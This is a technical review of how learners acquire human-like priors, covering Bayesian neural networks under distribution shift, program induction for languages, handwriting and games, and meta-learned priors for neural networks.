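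Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement-learning agent, a network that learns by trial and error from rewards. They used a smaller game because the full one was too hard for the agents of the time. Hiding the objects' meanings, hiding the objects among decoys, or disguising the platforms and ladders made no significant difference to the agent. However, it needed nearly twice as many actions when things of the same kind no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which has one of the human expectations built in. It searches for the same visual patterns all over an image and so implicitly treats similar-looking things alike.

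The agent was unaffected by the other cues, but this did not make it a better player than people. In a similar small game, people needed about 3,000 actions with familiar pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the agent needed about 4 million with either. People evidently had other useful knowledge, such as how arrow keys usually work. When Dubey and colleagues reversed the arrow keys in the larger game, people's average time rose to about 3 minutes.

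Human priors helped in these games only as far as the games matched them. Players took 4.3 minutes when objects appeared as plain blocks, which made their knowledge of objects useless, and 6.1 minutes when misleading pictures made that knowledge harmful. In another game, a robot could walk straight to a princess or first look for rewards in hidden places. All 30 participants assumed that the princess was the goal, but reaching her ended the game, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

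### Whether people update as Bayes' rule prescribes

Lake and colleagues extended their number-game experiment to three more tasks to see where people depart from Bayesian models. They again took a network that imitated a Bayesian model and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on human answers. The table gives each model's score on human answers withheld from training. The score is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to people's answers, so a score closer to zero is better.

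| Task | Bayesian model | Network imitating it | Network trained only on human answers | Network trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number game | −31,333 | −31,436 | −31,465 | −28,158 |
| Logical rules about sets of shapes | −79,023 | −77,250 | −106,926 | −69,424 |
| Sorting objects into two categories | −5,554 | −5,601 | −5,925 | −5,261 |
| Instructions in an invented language | Not calculated | −466 | −1,654 | −344 |

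The network with both kinds of training predicted people's answers best in every task. In the language task, it beat the imitating network by 123 points over 230 answers from 23 people, which means it gave each answer about 1.7 times as much probability on average. Networks trained only on human answers did worst in every task, so the Bayesian prior was a useful starting point even where people departed from it.

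People mostly departed from it by favouring simpler rules. In the number game, fine-tuning strengthened rules such as "even numbers" and "ending in 6" and weakened rules about powers and multiples. In the second task, where the correct rule might be "the largest blue object in the set", people leaned towards "blue". The rules that best described the fine-tuned network's answers used 2.2 fewer operations on average than those for the imitating network. In the sorting task, rules about a single feature, such as colour, also became more influential.

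In the invented language, people learned to turn made-up words into rows of coloured circles. About 24 per cent of their errors came from matching each word to exactly one circle, compared with 10 per cent of the imitating network's errors. People also tended to keep the words in order when a rule required them to reverse it, which the imitating network never did. The fine-tuned network acquired both habits, but matching each word to one circle accounted for 44 per cent of its errors, a larger share than in people.

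These departures could reflect a different prior or different updating. Lake and colleagues partly separated the two in the number game by fitting the Bayesian model to human answers. Fitting a new prior weight for each of the model's roughly 5,000 hypotheses gave a score of −31,419, slightly worse than the original. When they also fitted the probability of every number under every hypothesis, the score rose to −28,737, closing 82 per cent of the gap to the fine-tuned network. A single adjustment to the strength of all updating made little difference.

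The original model's main error in this task was therefore probably its likelihood. For example, the size principle makes the numbers 66 and 78 about ten times as probable under "multiples of 6" as under "even numbers", yet people were often drawn to the even numbers. People could still be following Bayes' rule with an unusual likelihood. But the last Bayesian model had more than 500,000 adjustable parameters, so its success is weak evidence that people calculate in this way. The fine-tuned network's better score doesn't resolve this either, because fine-tuning can change the prior, the likelihood or the form of the inference.

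### What "human-like" can mean

A learner can be human-like because it reproduces people's answers, including their mistakes, or because it shares the preferences behind those answers. Imitating people more closely does not necessarily make a learner more accurate. In the task with sets of shapes, fine-tuning made it much better at predicting human answers, but the imitating and fine-tuned networks both labelled 69 per cent of the objects correctly. A machine that copied people's habit of keeping words in order would make avoidable errors whenever a rule reversed them.

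People also differ from one another. In the sorting task, adults aged 18 to 21 were correct 78.6 per cent of the time, compared with 65.9 per cent for adults aged 60 to 87. The participants had to remember earlier examples, so some of this difference may reflect memory rather than expectations. A network tuned to one group's answers would copy the effects of both memory and expectations.

For generalisation to new distributions, it is more useful to define a human-like prior as one that favours the conclusions people favour when the examples leave several open. The experiments suggest that people favour straight lines, combinations of familiar parts, distinct objects and simple rules, and that they expect similar-looking things to behave similarly. A machine with these preferences should learn quickly in a game with ordinary keys and doors, but it would probably also walk straight to the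 princess and miss the hidden rewards.

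## Averaging over network weights

A standard neural network learns one set of weights, while a Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of all the sets that are plausible given the data. The Bayesian network's prior is a probability distribution over the weights, usually the same bell curve around zero for each one. It has no built-in preference for straight lines, familiar objects or short rules. Standard training often uses the same prior implicitly, so comparing the two networks isolates the effect of averaging.

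### From a prior over weights to a prediction

Let w be one complete setting of the network's weights. Each setting is a hypothesis, because it determines the network's output for every input. The designer chooses a prior p(w), typically an independent normal distribution for each weight with mean 0 and variance σ². After n training examples, Bayes' rule gives the posterior

p(w | D) ∝ p(w) p(y₁ | x₁, w) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, w)

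where ∝ means "is proportional to". To predict the output y for a new input x, the network averages over this posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Suppose 70 per cent of the posterior probability lies on weight settings that give an apple a 0.9 chance of being bruised, and 30 per cent on settings that give it a 0.2 chance. The averaged prediction is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

Standard training looks for the single setting with the highest posterior density, known as the maximum a posteriori or MAP setting. With a normal prior, this means maximising

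log p(D | w) − Σ wᵢ² / 2σ²

The second term is weight decay, a common penalty that pulls each weight towards zero unless the data pull it elsewhere.

This prior is generic, but it still makes some functions far more probable than others, as Mingard and colleagues found with random weights. Wilson and Izmailov cite an experiment in which passing small photographs through a convolutional network with random weights raised a simple classifier's accuracy on them from 54 to 71 per cent.

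### Approximating the average

Nobody can calculate the integral exactly for a network with millions of weights, so most methods choose a limited number of weight settings and average their predictions.

| Method | Where the settings come from |
|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) | A simulated particle slides over the posterior's surface; its stopping points become exact samples in the long run |
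| Variational inference | A simple distribution, usually normal, fitted as closely as possible to the posterior |
| Laplace approximation | A normal distribution centred on the MAP setting, with a width that depends on the curvature there |
| SWAG | A normal distribution fitted to the settings that gradient descent passes through late in training |
| Deep ensemble | Several networks trained separately from different random starting weights |

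Wilson and Izmailov argue that averaging should help large networks in particular, because many different weight settings fit the training data about equally well but make different predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Averaging lowers confidence where these predictions differ, while a single network's confidence doesn't reflect the differences. Neighbouring settings tend to make similar predictions, so an approximate average improves more by including settings from separate regions, called basins, than by sampling one basin thoroughly.

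They checked this on a small problem for which 200 runs of HMC gave a nearly exact answer. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to that answer than variational inference, which was far too confident in the gaps between the data. They therefore count deep ensembles as approximate Bayesian averaging, although many other researchers call them non-Bayesian. They also introduced MultiSWAG, which applies SWAG to several independently trained networks. MultiSWAG assigned more probability to the correct labels of heavily blurred photographs than deep ensembles did.

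### When a more faithful average does worse

If these gains came from following Bayes' rule, a more accurate average should do better still. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tested this in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. A single sample could require tens of thousands of passes through the training data, so they spread the work over 512 processors. The resulting networks beat both conventionally trained networks and deep ensembles on data like the training set, but generalised surprisingly poorly to shifted data.

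*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) investigated why. In one example, a network was trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of things. The Bayesian average was over 5 percentage points more accurate than the MAP network on ordinary test images. On heavily pixelated images, the Bayesian average was 44 per cent accurate, compared with 69 per cent for the MAP network.

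They found similar failures with handwritten digits. When they added fog or changed the brightness, one Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90 per cent accuracy. Convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers did nearly 20 points worse with Bayesian averaging than with MAP training. But the Bayesian networks remained competitive when they rotated, stretched or moved the digits.

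The digits' black margins illustrate the cause. A corner pixel is 0 in every training image, so the network multiplies the weights on that pixel by 0 throughout training. The likelihood of the data is therefore the same whatever value such a weight takes, and the weight's posterior equals its prior. Similarly, the odds between two rules stay fixed when the rules agree on all training inputs.

Suppose 100 such pixels take the value 0.5 in a test image, and the prior variance of each weight is 1. Together they add 0.5w₁ + … + 0.5w₁₀₀ to the input of a first-layer unit. This term has variance 100 × 0.5² × 1 = 25 and standard deviation 5. In a MAP network, weight decay has set all 100 weights to zero, so the term is exactly 0.

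Averaging over many sampled networks does not remove the problem. The random additions average to zero, but their effects on the units' outputs do not. For example, a rectified linear unit whose other inputs sum to −1 should output 0, but with random additions of standard deviation 5, its output averages about 1.5 across the sampled networks. In a model that is linear in its weights, the additions would cancel, and the average prediction would match the MAP prediction.

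The same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant in training. For instance, if two sensors always give equal readings, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. The difference keeps its prior spread, which affects predictions when one sensor fails. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested this by adding noise to digit images. Noise in directions that barely varied during training hurt the Bayesian network but not the MAP network, while noise in the most variable directions affected both about equally.

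Deep ensembles avoid the problem because they average MAP networks, and SWAG also stays close to MAP training. The protection comes mainly from weight decay, since gradient descent without it leaves the unused weights at their random starting values. The success of both methods under distribution shift is therefore weak evidence for exact Bayesian averaging.

Setting those weights to zero treats an input that never varied in training as irrelevant. This suits stray marks in the corner of a digit image, but it would be wrong for a warning lamp that never lit up during training. A MAP network would ignore the lamp when it came on. The HMC network would respond at random, because its prior contains no useful information about the lamp either.

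### Priors matched to the data

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proposed a prior for the first layer that depends on how the training inputs vary. In each direction, the prior variance of the weights is

α × (variance of the training inputs in that direction) + ε

where α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. For a pixel that is always black, only ε remains. If ε is 0.0001, the standard deviation in the example with 100 pixels falls from 5 to 0.05. This prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

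With the new prior, Bayesian networks became competitive with deep ensembles in two of the test settings, a fully connected network on digits and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The gains were largest on noisy images and on images from other collections. The prior alone helped little with a convolutional network on digits, and the Bayesian network still did worse than MAP training on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. Priors that merely allowed more extreme weights did not solve the problem.

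### Priors learned from other data

A prior can also carry information from earlier training. In *Pre-Train Your Loss*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) started with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They used SWAG to fit a normal distribution around its weights, then widened the distribution because weights that suit ImageNet may not suit the next task. They used the widened distribution as the prior for CIFAR-10.

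They tested the result on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 new photographs from the same ten categories, collected in a similar way. People find these images about as easy as the originals, but networks make many more errors on them. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10.1 images that each learner misclassified after training on different numbers of CIFAR-10 images.

| Learner | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images | 50,000 images |
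|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prior, averaged predictions | 59.9 | 43.0 | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| Learned prior, single setting | 63.9 | 48.0 | 20.1 | 9.8 |
| ImageNet weights as starting point only, single setting | 69.0 | 52.0 | 21.3 | 10.3 |
| Generic prior, averaged predictions | 78.5 | 59.0 | 32.0 | 11.3 |

With 1,000 images, averaging lowered the error by 5 points when both learners had the learned prior. Replacing the generic prior with the learned one lowered it by 16 points when both learners averaged, but those 16 points partly reflect broader training, because the learned prior includes information from ImageNet. A closer test of the prior is to compare it with using the ImageNet weights only as a starting point, so that both learners benefit from the same earlier training. In that comparison, between single-setting learners, the prior lowered the error by 4 points.

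The full method's advantage was smaller under the distribution shift. With 1,000 training images, its error rate on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images was 15.2 percentage points lower than that of the network that used ImageNet only as a starting point. On CIFAR-10.1, it was 9 points lower.

*Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (Rochussen and Fortuin, 2026) learned a weight prior from many related datasets instead of one large one. For each layer except the last, a helper network turns every example into a target value and a noise level. An exact formula for linear regression then gives the posterior over that layer's weights. Training across the datasets adjusts the helper networks and the prior together so that the model predicts well on the part of each dataset not used to compute the posterior.

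The method found priors that produced realistic sawtooth curves, step functions and heartbeat signals. Rochussen and Fortuin then compared a learned prior with a generic one under six ways of approximating the posterior. In one test, the models predicted rainfall in central Europe with no rainfall observations from Switzerland. In this test and three artificial tasks, the learned prior almost always improved the predictions. The approximations still differed considerably, so a good approximation remained necessary.

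In the three artificial tasks, the test datasets came from the same process as the training datasets, so the learned prior was almost bound to suit them. In a harder test using shellfish measurements, the models learned from one dataset of males and another of females, then had to predict the ages of infants. A fully adjustable prior overfitted the two training datasets, and the best results came from learning 80 per cent of the prior and leaving the rest generic. The method also needs several related datasets to learn a good prior.

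### Accuracy and calibration under shift

Averaging can make a network's confidence more trustworthy even when it barely improves accuracy. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if it makes 100 predictions with 90 per cent confidence and only 60 are correct, its calibration error on them is 30 percentage points. A classifier can be perfectly calibrated but useless if it ignores the input and always reports how common each class is. The Brier score therefore reflects both calibration and how well the predictions distinguish between classes. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, so lower scores are better.

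*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) compared calibration methods on shifted images, text and advertising data. Temperature scaling, which rescales a trained network's confidence to match held-out data, worked well on undistorted images, but its calibration error grew sharply as the images became more distorted. Deep ensembles stayed better calibrated. Five networks gave most of the benefit, but doubling the width of a single network did not reproduce it.

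On handwritten digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images but the best Brier score once the digits were strongly rotated or moved. It was less often confidently wrong. Most of the methods still gave confident answers to images that contained no digits.

A prior can be designed to counter this kind of overconfidence. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) let the prior depend on both the training inputs and the new inputs, so that uncertainty rises far from the training data. They trained the model on small random samples of the training set that imitate possible covariate shifts, and report substantially better uncertainty estimates.

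In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) test updating with the prior held fixed. They trained two kinds of network to identify sleep stages from recordings of mice, then tested them on five datasets with different laboratories, genetic backgrounds or species. For each kind of network, they chose one generic prior and used it with nine approximation methods. The table gives results for MAP training and two of these methods. A higher F1 score means better accuracy, with each sleep stage weighted equally.

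| Network and method | F1, familiar data | F1, shifted data | Brier score, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Sleep, MAP | 89.7 | 76.0 | 24.2 |
| U-Sleep, deep ensemble | 91.7 | 82.1 | 16.2 |
| U-Sleep, MultiSWAG | 91.9 | 82.5 | 16.5 |
| CNN-GRU, MAP | 90.5 | 77.1 | 21.5 |
| CNN-GRU, deep ensemble | 91.3 | 79.7 | 18.7 |
| CNN-GRU, MultiSWAG | 91.9 | 78.9 | 19.3 |

Averaging over separately trained networks helped more on shifted data than on familiar data. The best method recovered just under half of the accuracy that the MAP network lost for U-Sleep, but only about a fifth for CNN-GRU. Temperature scaling barely changed the Brier scores, so averaging did more than lower the confidence of every prediction. These gains do not contradict the failures of more exact averaging, because none of the nine methods was HMC and the best ones average networks that start from MAP training.

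With a generic prior, then, updating alone mainly protects against relying on one arbitrary solution among many that fit the data, and it cannot add knowledge that the prior lacks. Sørensen and colleagues also tested Spindle, an older system that combines a neural network with a model of how sleep stages follow one another. On the shifted data, its agreement with human scorers, corrected for chance, was 79.7 per cent, against 79.5 per cent for the best averaging method. The comparison slightly favours Spindle, because its designers had assembled four of the five shifted datasets. But Spindle assigned much less probability to the correct stages than the ensembles did, so building in knowledge of sleep improved its answers without making its confidence reliable.

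## Searching for short programs that explain the data

Program induction is the most literal way to give a machine a human-like prior. Each hypothesis is a small program that could have produced the data, and shorter programs have higher prior probability. The learner searches for a short program that makes the data probable. A program can express a rule that holds for inputs of any length, so a learner that finds the right program should generalise to lengths not seen in training, where standard networks often fail.

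### Why "any number of a's" beats a list

The designer first chooses a set of primitives, the basic operations that programs combine. *One model for the learning of language* (Yang and Piantadosi, 2022) uses about twenty. Some join strings or remove a string's first letter, one tosses a weighted coin, and another lets a program call itself. A program's prior weight is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so each extra symbol lowers it.

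Suppose the learner sees the strings "a", "aa" and "aaa", and each symbol multiplies a program's prior weight by 1/10. One program that fits is

F = pair(if(flip(1/3), ε, F(ε)), a)

Here ε is the empty string, flip(1/3) is a coin that lands heads a third of the time, and pair adds a letter to the end of a string. On heads, the program outputs a single a. On tails, it runs itself again and adds an a to the result. It can produce any number of a's, and it produces n of them with probability (2/3)ⁿ⁻¹ × 1/3. A program that produces only the three observed strings has to spell out each case:

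pair(if(flip(1/3), ε, pair(if(flip(1/3), ε, pair(ε, a)), a)), a)

This program has 13 symbols and F has 7, so the prior favours F by a million to one.

The likelihood favours the list only slightly. Both programs produce "a" with probability 1/3 and "aa" with probability 2/9, but the list produces "aaa" three times as often as F does, because it never produces anything longer. After the three examples, the odds are still about 330,000 to 1 for F, and the learner expects 30 per cent of future strings to be longer than any it has seen. If the language really contains only three strings, each further "aaa" multiplies the odds for the list by 3, and the list overtakes F at the thirteenth "aaa", counting the one already seen. A single "aaaa" would eliminate the list.

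Measured in bits, the comparison is the same. Each symbol takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so the list program is 20 bits longer than F but shortens the description of the three strings by only 1.6 bits. Researchers call this a description-length prior, because the most probable program gives the shortest total description of the rule and the data. Yang and Piantadosi's learner showed the same preference, learning "any number of a's" more easily than a list of three or four strings.

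### Formal languages

A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule, such as some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Yang and Piantadosi tested their learner on 56 simple formal languages, many of which linguists use as models of patterns in human languages. The learner saw between 1 and 100,000 strings from each language, all of them valid. They used the same primitives, prior and search method for every language.

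The learner often needed fewer than ten strings to learn a rule. When the rule was equal runs of a's, b's and c's, it scored almost perfectly after about 10 strings, while a learner that memorised its examples would have needed about 100,000. For equal runs of a's and b's, it found a program that writes an a and a b and, depending on a coin toss, runs itself again between them, so the program is correct for runs of any length.

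That exactness follows from the program, but the experiment did not measure it. The score covered only the 25 most common strings, and the training strings came from the same distribution of lengths. One pattern, taken from a study of human learners, tested new combinations more directly. Its training data left out some valid strings, and the learner generated many valid strings it had not seen.

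McCoy and Griffiths later tested a standard recurrent network, which reads a string one symbol at a time, on the same 56 languages. It needed about ten times as many examples to reach the same score. This comparison measures how many examples each system needs, but not how the network would handle much longer strings.

The program learner also came close to a small English-like grammar after a few hundred strings. After 200 strings, however, programs with similar posterior probabilities still differed on some rare strings, where the choice between them depends largely on the prior.

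### Handwritten characters

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) applied the method to handwriting. Its model, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), represents each character as a program for moving a pen. The program sets the number of strokes, builds each one from short movements, and positions it relative to earlier strokes. Running the program again with slightly different movements produces another example of the same character.

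BPL's prior comes from recordings of people drawing characters in 30 alphabets. Given an image of a new character, the model proposes several programs for drawing it and refines the most promising ones. It then calculates how probable a second image would be if the same program had produced it.

In the main test, the learner saw one image of a character from an unfamiliar alphabet and had to find another example of it among 20 characters from that alphabet. People chose wrongly 4.5 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for random guessing.

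| Learner | Errors after training on 30 alphabets | Errors after training on 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.0% and 4.3% (two sets) |
| BPL without learned variation between examples | 11.0% | Not reported |
| BPL limited to one stroke per character | 14.0% | Not reported |
| Network designed for learning from one example | 8.0% | Not reported |
| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% | 22.3% and 24.0% (two sets) |

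The smaller training set barely affected BPL but raised the standard network's errors by about 70 per cent. Without its multi-stroke programs, BPL did no better than that network. However, BPL learned from pen movements as well as images, while the networks trained on images alone.

Researchers reported much better results with later networks, but *The Omniglot challenge* (2019) points out that many were tested on an easier task, in which the characters came from different alphabets. On the original task, *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) lists 86.3 per cent accuracy for prototypical networks, a leading method of the time, and 96.7 per cent for BPL. With a minimal training set, prototypical networks scored 69.9 per cent and BPL 95.8 per cent.

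*Local Contrast Learning* (2018) nevertheless reports a neural network that scored 98.92 per cent on the original task, better than both BPL and people, after training on 964 characters. A built-in theory of pen strokes is therefore unnecessary when the learner has trained on many related characters, and it helps most when there are few to train on.

### The sound rules of human languages

The English plural ends in a different sound in "dogs", "cats" and "horses". A linguist can explain all three with one suffix, /z/, and rules that change it after certain sounds. Ellis, Albright and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesizing theories of human language with Bayesian program induction*, built a system that looks for such explanations. Given a table of words and their meanings, it tries to infer the stems, prefixes and suffixes, and an ordered list of sound rules. Its prior favours short word parts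 and few, simple rules. The likelihood is 1 if the rules reproduce every word exactly and 0 otherwise.

Ellis and colleagues tested the system on 70 textbook problems from 58 languages. It recovered all the word parts in 60 per cent of the problems and most of them in 79 per cent. In a sample of 15 problems graded by hand, when the system found the correct word parts, it almost always found the correct rules too. They compared the system with simplified versions of itself and with SyPhon, a faster rule learner that failed on 76 per cent of the problems. The main study did not compare it with a neural network, so these results can't show that it has an advantage over neural networks.

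The study does show how a prior can prevent a false generalisation. In a Polish problem, the textbook's author had accidentally chosen only stems with the vowels o or u. One candidate grammar turned this accident into a rule, much as the sorting camera might learn that blue crates mean bruised apples, but the system's most probable grammar did not include that rule.

The system can also learn part of its prior from other languages. It looked for kinds of rule that recurred across 30 of the problems, without seeing the correct answers, and gave those kinds more prior weight. On the hardest problems, it then solved an average of 31 percentage points more of each problem. Some of those problems may have been among the 30, so the result does not cleanly measure generalisation to new languages.

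### Learning a video game from its objects

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, an agent designed to have the kind of expectations about objects that helped people in the video games of Dubey and colleagues. EMPA assumes that a game contains kinds of objects, that objects affect each other only on contact, and that the player wins or loses when some kind of object runs out. It uses Bayes' rule to weigh possible descriptions of the game, seeks out contacts it has not yet seen, and plans its moves by simulating the most probable description.

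EMPA's prior gives every game description the same weight, so it has no preference for short ones. Its human-like assumptions lie entirely in which games the description language can express. With ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ such games, and identifying one takes about 125 bits of evidence. An agent can gather that much in several hundred well-chosen moves.

Three hundred people played a set of 90 games in which every object was a plain coloured block. Tsividis and colleagues scored learners on how many levels they won and how few moves they needed. EMPA scored within a factor of ten of people in 79 games. Double DQN, a widely used trial-and-error network, scored more than 100 times worse than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times worse in 22.

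Much of this gap comes from how the network explores. People usually finished a game within 1,000 moves, while Double DQN was still moving at random. Tsividis and colleagues say they intended the comparison with Double DQN to measure how much human-like knowledge could help, not to present the network as a rival account of human learning.

The games also contained a modest covariate shift, because each new level rearranged the same kinds of objects. In one game, the player must catch butterflies before they reach all the cocoons. Double DQN won the first four levels in as few as 20,000 moves but failed to win the fifth within a million, because its learned strategy did not suit the slightly different layout of obstacles. EMPA won all five levels within 1,000 moves. It had learned what each object does, so it could make a new plan for the new layout.

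### Where program search breaks down

The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. With ten choices per symbol, there are up to 10 million sequences of 7 symbols and 10 trillion of 13. Changing one symbol can also completely change a program's output, so the learner cannot rely on many small improvements as gradient descent does. Yang and Piantadosi made the search easier by giving partial credit to programs that get the beginning of a string right. Ellis and colleagues' learner starts with a small set of rules and, when they fail to explain a word, looks for the smallest change to the rules that would explain it.

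These shortcuts make the search possible but can miss the best program, even when the prior favours it. The cross-language prior in the sound-rule study helped partly by steering the search away from dead ends.

The search is still slow. McCoy and Griffiths report that Yang and Piantadosi's learner took between 1 minute and 7 days per language, while their own network needed at most 2.5 minutes. They also judged the program learner too slow to use on 8.5 million words of speech from parents to children. The sound-rule system took 3.6 hours on average.

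Natural data also contain errors and exceptions. If a theory has zero likelihood whenever a word doesn't fit it, one misheard word can force the sound-rule system to add a false rule or reject the right theory. Textbook problems avoid this because textbook writers choose clean examples. Yang and Piantadosi's learner tolerates errors at the ends of strings, but they do not know how to extend it to a vocabulary of thousands of words. EMPA assumes that contact between the same kinds of objects always has the same effect, so a game whose rules involve chance could mislead it.

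These systems cannot learn a rule that their language cannot express, because such a rule has a prior of zero. The sound-rule system cannot copy syllables, a process used to form words in Tagalog. EMPA considers only games that end when the number of some kind of object reaches zero, so it could never learn that a player wins by collecting any five of seven coins. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work as well in worlds that match its assumptions less closely.

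A language can also express a rule but make it so long that the learner is unlikely to find it. Yang and Piantadosi's learner struggled with strings that contain equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in any order. People can describe this rule in a few words, but it is awkward to write with the learner's primitives.

### How much the designer supplies

In these experiments, the designers knew a good deal about the test before choosing the hypotheses. This is clearest for EMPA, whose designers wrote its theories in a subset of the language that defines the games. It received a list of objects and their positions, so it didn't have to find them in an image. Its designers also supplied its methods for exploring and planning. When they replaced its exploration with largely random moves, or removed several planning aids, it failed about as often as Double DQN. The thousandfold gains therefore reflect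 the whole system, including but not limited to its prior over game rules.

Ellis and colleagues varied how much knowledge they built into their system. Replacing a detailed description of how the mouth makes sounds with a simpler one lowered the system's accuracy. When they removed sound features and long-distance rules, it could solve only the easiest problems. For experiments modelled on studies of infants, they built in the concept of a syllable. The system could then learn a pattern such as the repeated last syllable in "wofefe" from very few words, whereas it needed more examples without that concept.

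Yang and Piantadosi's learner is harder to dismiss in this way, since it used the same general primitives for all 56 languages. *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?* singles out one primitive, which inserts one string into another, as unlike the rest. Yang and Piantadosi included it because it gives short descriptions of patterns in which related symbols are far apart. But the program they print for equal runs of a's and b's does not use it, so the learner's success on that language does not depend on a specially convenient primitive.

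They also argue that a space of all programs requires less built-in information than a handpicked set of grammars, in response to the objection that a learner with infinitely many hypotheses has more knowledge built in than one with a few. They compare their learner to Borges's imaginary library of every possible book. "All possible books" is a very short description, while specifying the contents of any one book takes much longer.

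This is a good reply to the objection about the number of hypotheses, but it doesn't settle which primitives to use, and that choice determines which programs are short. It also can't be used to defend EMPA or the sound-rule system, whose languages cover much narrower sets of possibilities.

Other critics doubted the test itself. Kodner and colleagues showed that a simple model that predicts each symbol from the few before it also scores well on some of the formal languages. In *Reply to Kodner et al*, Piantadosi and Yang (2022) answered that such a model is enough for those languages but fails on ones that require unlimited memory, such as one whose strings have equal runs of a's and b's. Murphy and Leivada objected that the learner acquires strings without their structure or meaning. In *Reply to Murphy and Leivada*, Piantadosi and Yang (2022) responded that the learner could not produce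 correct strings it had never seen without finding some structure, and that meanings would probably make learning easier. Neither reply shows that the method can handle ordinary speech.

Lake and colleagues defend BPL more modestly. They acknowledge that its causal knowledge of drawing is built in, and suggest that a machine could learn it instead. Tsividis and colleagues likewise expect that networks might acquire EMPA's assumptions by other means. On this view, the experiments show which assumptions are useful and roughly how much data they save, whatever kind of machine uses them. McCoy and Griffiths tested that idea with their network, which acquired a prior much like Yang and Piantadosi's and needs no program search.

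## Transferring a Bayesian prior into a network

Yang and Piantadosi's program learner needs few examples because its prior favours short programs, but its search is slow. McCoy and Griffiths tried to keep such a prior without the search, using a method they call inductive bias distillation. They sampled thousands of languages from a prior over formal languages, then trained a neural network on them so that it would learn new languages from few examples. The resulting network differs from the standard network in their comparison only in its starting weights.

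### Sampling the practice languages

McCoy and Griffiths built their prior from a small set of primitives, most of which come from regular expressions, a common notation for patterns in text. For example, "concat" joins strings, "or" chooses between two strings, and "plus" repeats a string one or more times, so concat(a, plus(c), or(f, b)) describes an a, then one or more c's, then either f or b. Languages that need fewer primitives have higher prior probability.

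Ordinary regular expressions cannot describe some patterns found in human languages, so McCoy and Griffiths extended them in two ways. Their version of "plus" can insert each new copy in the middle of the string, which turns "ab" into "aabb" and then "aaabbb". A "synchrony" primitive makes separate parts of a string correspond, as in "accdaccd".

Yang and Piantadosi's primitives could not be reused unchanged to train the network. In a sample of 10,000 languages from the prior those primitives define, 94.4 per cent contained only one string, and 98.6 per cent contained no string longer than one symbol. This does not harm a program learner, because the data soon rule out trivial programs. But a network trained on languages sampled from this prior would spend nearly all its practice on trivial ones. The network's prior therefore differs from the program learner's, though both favour short descriptions.

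### Training the starting weights

The network was a long short-term memory (LSTM) model, which reads a string one symbol at a time while maintaining an internal memory. Its task was to predict the next symbol or the end of the string. McCoy and Griffiths trained its starting weights with model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced this method to find starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few steps of gradient descent.

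Let θ be the starting weights. For each practice language, MAML makes a copy of the network and trains the copy on some strings. With a single training step, the copy's new weights φ are

φ = θ − α ∇L_train(θ)

L_train is the error on the training strings, ∇ is the gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest), and α is the step size. This is the inner update. MAML then measures the copy's error on other strings from the same language and uses it to adjust the original starting weights:

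θ ← θ − β ∇_θ L_test(φ)

This is the outer update, with step size β. It uses the error after learning to change the weights that learning started from, so the next copy should learn the same language better.

An example with a single weight shows how this differs from training on all the tasks at once. Suppose the error is θ² on task A and (θ − 10)²/4 on task B. Ordinary training minimises the sum of the errors and settles at θ = 2. If a copy takes one inner step with α = 1/2, it reaches the ideal weight of 0 on task A from any starting point, but covers only a quarter of the distance to the ideal weight of 10 on task B. The best starting weight is 10, because a copy that starts there has no error on either task after one step. A copy that starts at 2 reaches only 4 on task B and has an error of 9.

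McCoy and Griffiths used 25,000 practice languages. For each one, they trained the copy on 1 to 20 batches of 10 strings and tested it on 1,000 strings after every batch. They added up these test errors, which favoured starting weights that led to fast learning. Ordinary training on all the strings from the same languages worked substantially worse, so exposure to many languages was not enough to explain the method's success.

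### Learning new formal languages

McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on the 56 formal languages that Yang and Piantadosi had used, none of which were among the practice languages. They gave it between 1 and 10,000 strings from each language. As in the earlier study, the score combined the proportion of the network's 25 most probable strings that belonged to the language with the proportion of the language's 25 most common strings that the network could produce.

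The network with meta-trained starting weights needed about as many examples as the program learner, while the same LSTM with random starting weights needed ten times as many. The meta-trained network also learned much faster than the program learner, taking between 10 milliseconds and 5 minutes per language, according to the published article. These times exclude the meta-training on 25,000 languages, which the network completes only once.

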